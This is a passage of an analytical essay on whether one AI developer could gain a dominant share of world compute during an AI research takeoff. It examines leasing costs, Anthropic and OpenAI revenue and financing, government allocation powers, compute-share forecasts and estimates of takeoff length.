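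The Defense Production Act could work faster here too. A president worried about the leading developer could use the Act's allocation power to send new chips to its rivals. If world compute kept tripling each year and a developer with 11% got no new chips for six months, its share would fall to about 6%. A rival or a cloud company might well ask for such an order. The leader could challenge it in court on the same grounds that rivals would use against a forced sale.

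Some proposals from 2026 would restrict what a leader does with its compute. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the *AI 2027* scenario, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Its plan would slow AI research, force the labs to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries, which is nearly the opposite of the merger in *AI 2027*.

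Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* outlines how the United States could prepare to slow the automation of AI research, partly by moving resources from the riskiest work to research that makes further automation safer. The authors aren't sure that slowing down would do more good than harm, and they want any measures to target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible damage.

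A limit on training or automated research might not lower the leader's compute share, because the leader would still receive new chips under its leases and could use them to serve customers. But it would have less reason to pay several times the normal price for more, and rivals that hadn't yet reached the limit would have time to catch up.

The government would have to prepare such a limit before the takeoff. It would need to know which training runs and research programs to stop, and have people who could check that the developer had stopped them. According to the 23 recommendations, their preferred strategy would be impossible to carry out without this preparation. A government might also decide against slowing its own leader if it feared a foreign competitor. In *AI 2027*, the president combines the American companies' compute because a Chinese developer is catching up.

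## Paying for it: revenue, capital and the price of compute

Unless a government gives it other companies' chips, a leading developer has to pay for its compute. Renting half of the AI capacity likely to come online in 2027 would cost $250 billion to $375 billion a year at current long-term prices. Anthropic, which was earning more than OpenAI by the autumn of 2026, had revenue of about $68 billion a year. It had enough cash for the first months of such an expansion. But the companies building the data centers would have to borrow over a trillion dollars, and their lenders would have to trust Anthropic to keep paying rent for years.

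### The bidding argument

The industry analyst Dylan Patel thinks the leading developers can afford a very large share because they earn more from each chip than anyone else. He explained why in August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A megawatt of AI compute costs $10 million to $15 million a year.
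2. Almost any competent company can earn a little more than that by running a freely available Chinese model, such as Kimi, and selling the output.
3. A developer with better models can charge more for what the same chips produce. Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt.
4. That developer can pay $25 million for its next megawatt and still make a profit, while a company that earns $16 million can't.
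5. Less productive users stop renting, and owners who earn little from their own chips lease them to the developer.
6. The developer uses its profits and extra chips to train better models, which raise its revenue per megawatt again.

Some evidence supports the fifth step. SpaceX leased out chips that it could have used for its own models. By December 2026, brokers were reporting that some AI startups were quietly trying to sublet servers, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

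SpaceX's tenants have also paid far more than $15 million per megawatt a year. The published terms imply about $27 million for Anthropic's original lease and about $48 million for Google's. But those two leases cover only about 0.8 GW, so they are weak evidence of what a developer would have to pay for 25 GW.

Dylan Patel thinks OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get about 70% of new compute in 2028. He expects most compute to sell for less than $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027, because most landlords need a signed tenant before they can borrow and so can't hold out for a high price. SpaceX and Meta can build with their own money and look for a tenant once the chips are running, when a developer in a hurry will pay much more.

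The landlord wouldn't keep all of the increase. If developers paid $40 million per megawatt, Nvidia could charge more for its chips, and the memory makers could charge Nvidia more. A high bid would therefore push up the cost of new data centers for everyone, including the leader.

### Does Anthropic earn $50 million per megawatt?

Anthropic's accounts offer a check on this figure. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or $2.08 of revenue for each dollar spent on compute. If a megawatt cost $10 million to $15 million, Anthropic's average revenue was $21 million to $31 million per megawatt rented.

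But most of that compute didn't serve customers. Dylan Patel estimates that a frontier developer uses about 50% of its compute for research experiments, 10% for training the models it releases and 40% for inference. If Anthropic divides its compute this way, it earned $52 million to $78 million for each megawatt that served customers.

Kahn reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.3 billion. That is nearly $7 of revenue per dollar, or $68 million to $102 million per megawatt. (Kahn gives another $9.7 billion for research compute. The two amounts add up to more than Anthropic's total compute costs for those months, so the larger one probably includes the smaller.)

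So $50 million is plausible, and perhaps low, for a megawatt that serves customers, but it is about twice what Anthropic earns per megawatt on average. Tunguz's *revenue per megawatt* also uses the $50 million figure, but takes it from the same interview. The post does show that these profits are recent, since Anthropic spent $1.94 on compute for each dollar of revenue in 2024.

Average revenue per megawatt matters more for a leader that wants chips mainly for research. If 40% of its compute earns $50 million per megawatt and the rest earns nothing, the average is $20 million, which is the most the leader could pay per megawatt out of revenue even if it had no other costs. Its older leases would be cheaper, but they would cover only about 5 GW, compared with 25 GW at the new price.

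To pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt for all its compute, a leading developer would need to earn $62 million to $125 million from each megawatt that served customers. Dylan Patel thinks $70 million to $80 million per megawatt is possible by the end of 2027.

Better AI could raise revenue much further. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that if one H100 could do the work of a human software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the price in the summer of 2026. With Nvidia's GB200 chips, that comes to about $300 million per megawatt. He admits that millions of extra engineers might lower the value of each one, but he doubts it. Developers don't capture all the value of their models. Dylan Patel believes customers such as the trading firm Jane Street make far more from using the models than Anthropic or OpenAI makes from selling them.

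### Revenue and cash in 2026

According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), the two developers' combined annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025.

The table gives the companies' quarterly results, mostly from Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

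| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First-quarter revenue | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Second-quarter revenue | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Third-quarter revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Third-quarter operating loss | $0.6 billion | about $13.5 billion |

Anthropic's revenue is somewhat inflated in this comparison. When a customer buys tokens through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the part it receives.

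Revenue growth was less certain by the end of the year. Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, and its revenue for the quarter was running almost 20% below its projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

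OpenAI nonetheless forecasts that its revenue will triple to about $105 billion in 2027. It expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had planned, and another $40 billion in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*).

Anthropic has much more money to spend. According to Mowshowitz, it raised $141 billion before going public and still had $131 billion of that. Its November IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), though Dina, citing the Financial Times, puts the amount at more than $100 billion. Using the CBS figure, Anthropic could have about $210 billion, or somewhat less if existing shareholders sold some of the shares in the IPO.

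### Anthropic's $80 billion loss

Anthropic may be better able to outbid others for compute than its reported net loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026 suggests. According to Rijo, it had an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion over the same six months and an ordinary operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

Almost all of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that converts into shares worth $1 billion. If the shares rise to $5 billion, the company owes the investor something worth $4 billion more, and it has to record that increase as a loss even though it hasn't paid any money. Anthropic's notes rose sharply in value because investors thought the company was worth far more.

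Mowshowitz considers the notes already converted for practical purposes, so the loss barely affects what Anthropic can spend. Cash flow is a better guide. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half of the year, and Tully calculates that it had about $3.45 billion left after buying equipment. Even with the third quarter's small operating loss, it could roughly pay for the compute it had, with little left over for a much larger fleet.

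### What half of the new compute would cost

Dylan Patel expects the world to add 50 GW in 2027. The table shows what different fractions of that would cost per year once running. It assumes that the developer starts with 11% of world compute and that the world total grows 2.6 times during the year.

| Part of the 50 GW | Capacity | Developer's share after a year | Annual cost at $10–15 million per MW | Annual cost at $25–50 million per MW |
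|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5 GW | 20% | $125–188 billion | $313–625 billion |
| 50% | 25 GW | 35% | $250–375 billion | $625 billion–$1.25 trillion |
| 74% | 37 GW | 50% | $370–555 billion | $925 billion–$1.85 trillion |

The higher prices are more realistic for a developer that takes half of new compute. If its closest rival took another fifth, the two would together have 70%, the level at which Dylan Patel expects prices of $25 million or more.

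At current prices, half of the new capacity would cost 3.7 to 5.5 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. At the higher prices, it would cost 9 to 18 times that revenue. Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue that quarter. To support the new capacity at that ratio, it would need an extra $430 billion to $650 billion in annual revenue, even at current prices. The whole generative AI industry was earning only about $175 billion a year in June 2026, according to an estimate that You and Bye cite.

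Revenue could in principle grow that fast. Dwarkesh Patel points out that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, and another tenfold increase would bring it to roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. If it only tripled, from about $100 billion to $300 billion, it would roughly cover the new capacity at current prices but leave nothing for wages or existing leases.

The first year would cost less than the annual figure in the table, because a tenant pays for capacity only as it arrives. If the 25 GW came online evenly over twelve months, the leader would pay half the annual figure, or $125 billion to $188 billion at current prices. Anthropic could cover that with its $210 billion. At $25 million to $50 million per megawatt, the same cash would last seven to ten months.

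In a short takeoff, a developer with Anthropic's reserves would probably run out of chips to rent before it ran out of money. In a longer one, someone would have to pay to build more capacity. At $50 billion per gigawatt, 25 GW would cost $1.25 trillion. Dylan Patel expects companies worldwide to invest about $2 trillion in AI infrastructure in 2027, so well over half of that investment would depend on one tenant.

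### Rivals can bid too

The bidding argument explains why leading developers might outbid a bank or a small AI company, but it gives little reason to expect one leading developer to outbid another. If OpenAI and Anthropic can both pay $30 million per megawatt, they will tend to split the new capacity and drive up the price for each other. Dylan Patel's forecast for 2027 would leave each with perhaps a quarter.

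Competition also reduces what each developer earns from its chips. OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50% in the third quarter, which Bloomberg, as cited by Dina, attributes partly to new models and aggressive price cuts. Anthropic's growth slowed in the same quarter.

Dwarkesh Patel also argues that who benefits as AI improves depends partly on how close the competition is. If a developer's revenue grows tenfold while its compute grows threefold, its revenue per chip more than triples. A developer far ahead of its competitors can keep most of the extra revenue as profit and use it to bid for more compute. If several developers are close together, more of that money goes to chip owners.

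A clear lead could become more valuable as compute gets more expensive. If the leader's model completes a task in one chip-hour and a rival's needs two, the leader's model saves the customer $2 when a chip-hour costs $2, and $20 when it costs $20. The leader can charge up to that much extra. Dwarkesh Patel likens this to the Alchian–Allen effect, in which adding the same fixed cost to two products makes the better one relatively cheaper.

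But a rival can keep bidding even if its chips earn much less than the leader's. OpenAI's annualized revenue in the third quarter was $40 billion on roughly 4 GW, or about $10 million per megawatt, which barely covers the rent on that compute. It kept expanding because investors funded its losses. To take compute away from OpenAI, a leader would have to bid more than OpenAI could pay from its revenue plus the losses its investors were willing to fund.

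Google and Meta can also bid for compute with their advertising profits, and they would be less willing to give up their own chips once they knew that automated research worked.

### Research comes before revenue

A chip used for research earns nothing until the research leads to a model that customers can buy. This is a problem for the bidding argument during a takeoff, when automated research would make chips much more valuable to the leader before its revenue rose.

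Suppose the leader has 5 GW of compute, uses 40% of it to serve customers, and earns $50 million a year per megawatt serving them. Moving another 10% of the fleet from customers to research would reduce its revenue by $25 billion a year, or a quarter. The better its models become, the more revenue it loses by moving chips to research. Dylan Patel still expects developers to shift compute toward research, because they expect better AI to be worth more than current sales. He thinks Anthropic was already doing so in mid-2026, since its compute was growing steadily while its revenue gains had leveled off.

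Shareholders might object to the lost revenue, but at Anthropic they would have little power to prevent it. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust can choose a majority of the board. Anthropic also told investors in the prospectus that it aims to have AI help build its successors, which Mowshowitz describes as Anthropic's core business plan. Investors could still refuse to buy more shares.

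The leader might also hold back its best models, for safety or to stop rivals from copying them. In August 2026, Dylan Patel complained that OpenAI had not released Astra, its strongest model at the time, and that Anthropic was withholding a stronger version of its own. He thought this could stop revenue per megawatt from rising, because customers compare only the models they can buy. If a leader's public models were six months behind its internal ones and a rival was also six months behind, customers would see no difference between the companies. The leader then couldn't charge a premium, even though its private lead was growing.

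OpenAI has since released Astra. In a real takeoff, a developer might keep a model private for longer and earn money from it in other ways, such as trading on financial markets, as Jane Street does with the models it buys. But building such a business would take time, and large unexplained profits could attract attention. In the meantime, the developer would depend on its cash and on investors.

### Would investors pay for the rest?

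In the autumn of 2026, investors became much more cautious about AI. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of mostly technology shares, fell 5.5% on November 5, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip stocks lost about a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

Anthropic went public two weeks after that sell-off. It sold its shares at $83 each, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion. The price was above the range it had proposed (Oreskovic 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Three weeks earlier, investors had expected a valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. By early December, the company's valuation had fallen to $1.4 trillion. So the downturn reduced the price Anthropic could get, but it could still raise more than any company had in a previous listing.

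OpenAI had much more trouble raising money. It was seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had given investors more time to decide. It also had no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive (Dina relays these details from the Financial Times). The contrast suggests that investors would more readily support a developer that roughly covered its costs than one with large losses. But a leader that moved chips from customers to research during a takeoff would make its accounts look more like OpenAI's.

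The amounts would also be far larger. The two largest stock market listings in history, Anthropic's and SpaceX's $75 billion listing in June, together raised about $156 billion. That would pay for 25 GW for five to eight months at current prices.

Most of the construction money would have to come from lenders. In late November, the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the financial system (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Building 25 GW would take $1.25 trillion, about four times that amount.

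The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a developer that then spends the money on its chips. If the developer runs into trouble, the chip maker loses both an investment and a customer. Building data centers mainly for a single tenant would make this risk worse, because if that developer failed, its landlords could be left with a trillion dollars of data centers and no one able to pay the agreed rent.

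Higher interest rates alone wouldn't stop a profitable leader from expanding. A megawatt costs about $50 million to build, so each percentage point of interest adds at most $500,000 a year. Dylan Patel says Meta has borrowed at 5% to 6% and would happily pay 8%. That increase would add about $1.25 million to the annual cost of a megawatt, which is small compared with $50 million of revenue. He thinks Anthropic would pay 20% on its last billion dollars of borrowing, because that would still be cheaper than renting from SpaceX.

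Lenders can refuse to lend at any interest rate, though, if they doubt a tenant will survive. A five-year lease on 25 GW would commit the leader to between $1.25 trillion and $1.9 trillion at current prices, on top of the $900 billion that Anthropic already owes. A developer that kept its best model secret would also find it harder to prove it could pay. It might show the model privately to a few large lenders, but each one would increase the risk that rivals or governments found out.

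Credit conditions were already affecting the compute market in late November. Rents under multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell 30% to 40% in a few weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), relaying The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. New US export rules had left extra chips on the American market, while higher financing costs and construction delays had weakened demand. If the leading developers were ready to buy every available chip, the bidding argument would predict rising rents. However, Musk said that prices for large training clusters were still rising, so the surplus may have consisted mostly of small clusters that a frontier developer didn't want.

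Over several years, the build-out could also run into limits on borrowing across the economy. Dylan Patel's firm projects about $11 trillion of AI investment from 2024 to 2029, of which companies would borrow more than $5 trillion. He expects this to raise interest rates for banks, home buyers and governments, and thinks politicians might respond by restricting data centers.

A leading developer that could show early success with automated research might quickly change lenders' minds and borrow more than any company has tried to borrow before. Building the data centers would still take longer than raising the money.

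## Forecasts of concentration, set against the length of takeoff

Three forecasts from 2025 and 2026 imply that the largest developer will have about 20% of world compute at the end of 2027. None of them projects that a single developer will get more than half through ordinary buying and renting. Most estimates of a takeoff's length range from several months to about three years. If these estimates are right, a leader would rely on compute it had arranged beforehand for much of its takeoff.

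### The forecasts and their record so far

AI 2027's compute forecast, which Romeo Dean wrote in April 2025, starts from the supply of chips. Dean assumed that chips would become 1.35 times as efficient each year and that chip production would grow 1.65 times, so world compute would grow about 2.25 times a year. Dean then estimated who would use it, partly from announced spending and partly by judgment. With OpenAI standing in for the leader, its share of world compute rises from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. (The forecast gives the growth of this share as 1.5 times a year in one place and 1.4 in another, but getting from 5% to 20% in three years takes nearly 1.6.)

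By Dean's numbers, the leader would have about 8% of world compute at the end of 2025, but OpenAI had about 11%. Most of the difference comes from the starting point. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had 390,000 of about 5.3 million H100e at the end of 2024, or 7%. This was a higher share than Dean started from because fewer chips were running worldwide than he thought. OpenAI's share then grew by a factor of about 1.5 in 2025, as Dean had predicted.

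In 2026, OpenAI's compute has probably grown only about as fast as the world's. OpenAI will likely end the year with 11% to 13% of world compute, and Anthropic with 9% to 13%. Dean's forecast path puts the leader at 11% to 13% by then, so the forecast is now roughly on track.

Dean's forecast was less accurate on the details. Dean thought wafer shortages were very unlikely before 2028, but TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers became the tightest bottleneck in 2026. Dean also expected Google to devote 90% of its compute to frontier AI by the end of 2027, though Google still plans to give about half to its cloud business. xAI was expected to keep using all of its own chips, but SpaceX has leased much of xAI's compute to competitors.

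In May 2026, Epoch AI published a simpler calculation, which it called naïve. If the top two developers together use 20% of world compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, their combined share grows by a third each year. It reaches 40% in about two and a half years and about 80% in five.

By this calculation, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of world compute should rise from 18% at the end of 2025 to 24% at the end of 2026. The estimates above for the end of 2026 range from 20% to 26%, which fits the calculation, but one year of data can't confirm it.

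Small changes in the growth rates greatly change how long this would take. If the two developers' compute grew 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, they would need nine years to get from 20% to 80%. If their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew only 2.5-fold, they would need three years.

Epoch AI doesn't expect the trend to continue indefinitely. Once the two developers used most of the world's compute, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world total. For it to keep quadrupling, worldwide AI investment would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

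Dylan Patel's projection relies more on contracts and supply-chain data. In August 2026, he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI and Anthropic would get about 30% of the compute added that year and 40% to 50% of the compute added in 2027. He expects them to control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028, because they can outbid almost everyone else.

His figures for 2026 don't quite fit together. He says each developer started the year with about 2 GW or less and will end it with more than 5, and that the world will add 30 GW. If both end the year with just over 5 GW, they will have added 6 to 7 GW between them, which is 20% to 23% of the world's additions. To reach 30%, they would have to add 9 GW together and finish with more than 6 GW each.

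"More than 5" is consistent with that. Patel also counts the chips that Amazon uses to serve Anthropic's models as Anthropic's, and the two developers may be getting newer chips than the average customer. The discrepancy has little effect on the shares in later years, because the chips added in 2026 will soon be a small part of the total. If the two got 20% of the 2026 additions instead of 30%, their combined share at the end of 2028 would be only about one percentage point lower.

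The projection depends much more on 2028. Suppose world compute grows 2.6 times in 2027 and 2.2 times in 2028, as the supply of wafers suggests. If OpenAI and Anthropic get 45% of the compute added in 2027, they will need about 60% of the compute added in 2028 to have half of the world total. Patel talked about them getting 70% to 80% of the 2028 additions, which would give them 55% to 61% of the total, but he wasn't sure that Google, Meta and Amazon would sell that much.

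The goal of 100 GW for the two developers by the end of 2028 is very aggressive, as he says. By his numbers, reaching it would take more than 90% of the 70 GW he expects the world to add that year.

### What the forecasts imply for one developer

Epoch AI and Patel both count two developers together, so the table gives each developer half of the combined share. The table starts Epoch AI's calculation at the end of 2025 and assumes that Patel's two developers get 70% to 80% of the compute added in 2028.

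| End of year | AI 2027, leader | Epoch AI, one of two | Patel, one of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 11–13% | 13% | 13% |
| 2027 | 20% | 18% | 17–20% |
| 2028 | no forecast | 24% | 28–30% |
| 2030 | no forecast | 42% | no forecast |

The close agreement for 2027 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasts aren't independent. Dean used earlier Epoch AI estimates of who owned the world's chips, and later gave Epoch AI feedback on its May article. OpenAI's plans are a better check. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, OpenAI would have 16% to 21% of world compute.

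If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 58% of world compute at the end of 2028, the middle of the range for Patel's projection, one of them would need about six times as much as the other to have more than half and become dominant. But the gap between them has been closing in 2026. Anthropic began the year with about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI and may end it with about the same amount.

### How long a takeoff might last

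Estimates of the length of takeoff depend on which milestones mark its start and end. The AI Futures Project starts counting at the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Later milestones are top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans.

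In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gave 18 months as the time from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI at full speed. The project chose the number "for the sake of example", to show how a regulator could set a limit on risk. Two economic models from November 2026 adopted it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) treats it as an illustrative input and also tests lengths from 9 to 36 months. The companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), calls it the project's estimate, which is too strong.

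In Gan's model, the pace of progress depends on how productive AI has made research and on the square root of the compute used for research, so quadrupling that compute doubles the pace. Research becomes ten times as productive between the two milestones, and the developer's compute doubles every six months. The developer takes about 15 months to get halfway from the first milestone to the second and only three more to finish. Over those 18 months, its compute grows eightfold. If world compute triples each year, a developer that starts with 11% of it ends with 17%.

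In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and a 60% chance within three years. His median was therefore between one and three years.

The AI Futures Project updated its model in August 2026 to include the time it takes to train a new AI system after improving the software, which made takeoff somewhat slower in the model. Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo both expect a faster takeoff than the model predicts. Lifland's main reason is that AI could also speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy. A third author, Brendan Halstead, thinks a takeoff of more than five years would be quite unlikely once AI helps improve hardware. He also set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for delays the model might miss. Eighteen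 months is a reasonable middle value, but these forecasts don't support it much better than one year or two and a half years.

Other researchers measure takeoff from different starting points. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, start when AI has fully automated AI research. They ask whether the growing automated workforce would outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Using estimates from past AI progress, they calculate that progress could reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it. An older model from Open Philanthropy starts much earlier, when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. Its median time from there to 100% is three years.

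Researchers also disagree about when takeoff will start. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have median dates for the Automated Coder between 2027 and 2030. In a July 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median for full automation of AI research, according to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a later date.

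These forecasts can also change quickly. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The shift of more than a year is about as long as a developer waits for the first compute from a new lease, so one that timed its leases to the late-2029 forecast could get its chips too late.

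A later start would probably give the leader a larger starting share, but slower growth of world compute would offset much of that advantage. If a developer has 30% of world compute at the end of 2028 and the world total grows by a factor of 1.9 in 2029, the developer would still need about 72% of that year's additions to reach half.

### How much compute could arrive in time

The next table combines these lengths with the lead times of the routes to compute. It assumes that takeoff begins in January 2027 and that the leader has 11% of world compute. Each row also includes the routes in the rows above it.

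| Length of takeoff | Routes that deliver in time | Leader's share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | renting sites that are already running; opening leased sites early; buying companies with free chips | 12–15% |
| 12 months | leases signed before the takeoff; data centers in existing buildings | 12–18% |
| 18 months | the first leases and large chip orders placed after the takeoff began | 16–24% |
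| 3 years | data centers on bare land; larger chip allocations for two years in a row | 23–37% |

The first row assumes one or two leases as large as Anthropic's with SpaceX. The high end of the second row is what OpenAI or Anthropic might get in 2027, mostly under contracts they have already signed. The last two rows assume that suppliers give the leader 27% to 44% of new compute from the second year on.

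Google could also increase Google DeepMind's share of world compute by reassigning chips it already owns, but that would probably add only two to four percentage points within a year. Only a government transfer like the one in *AI 2027* could plausibly give one developer half of world compute within six months.

A longer takeoff wouldn't necessarily produce a dominant developer either. If the leader got 44% of new compute every year, its share of total compute would approach 44% but never exceed it. A takeoff of four or five years would leave time to build new chip factories, but rivals would compete for the chips too.

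Gan's formula gives a rough estimate of how much time extra compute would save, depending on when it arrives. A developer with four times as much research compute from the first day would finish in about 11 months instead of 18. If the extra compute arrived only after a year, the developer would finish in about 15 months. It could save about as much time by moving all the compute that serves its customers to research on the first day, but it would lose the revenue from them.

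### Would a larger share matter?

Better software might matter much more than a larger share of world compute. Chan and colleagues point out that a developer can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years. A developer with 11% of world compute could increase its compute about ninefold at most by taking everyone else's chips. If automated researchers made its AI systems ten times as efficient, it would gain slightly more without adding any chips. AI 2027 forecasts that the leader will go from an AI that can replace its best programmers to superintelligence during 2027, with less than a fifth of world compute for most of that time. The leader uses only 6% of its own compute to run automated researchers, enough for hundreds of thousands of copies.

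But those researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Dean expects experiments to take 35% of the leader's compute by late 2027, up from 6% in 2026. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI developers to estimate how easily extra research labor can replace compute. A value above 1 means labor can replace compute fairly easily, and zero means extra labor is useless without more compute. Their first model gave 2.58. Their second, which assumes that experiments must grow along with the largest AI models, gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither result is firm, because they had only 27 data points and assumed that every developer's research compute was always a third of its training compute. If the second model is closer to the truth, even a leader with millions of automated researchers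 could speed up its research only as fast as it got more chips for experiments.
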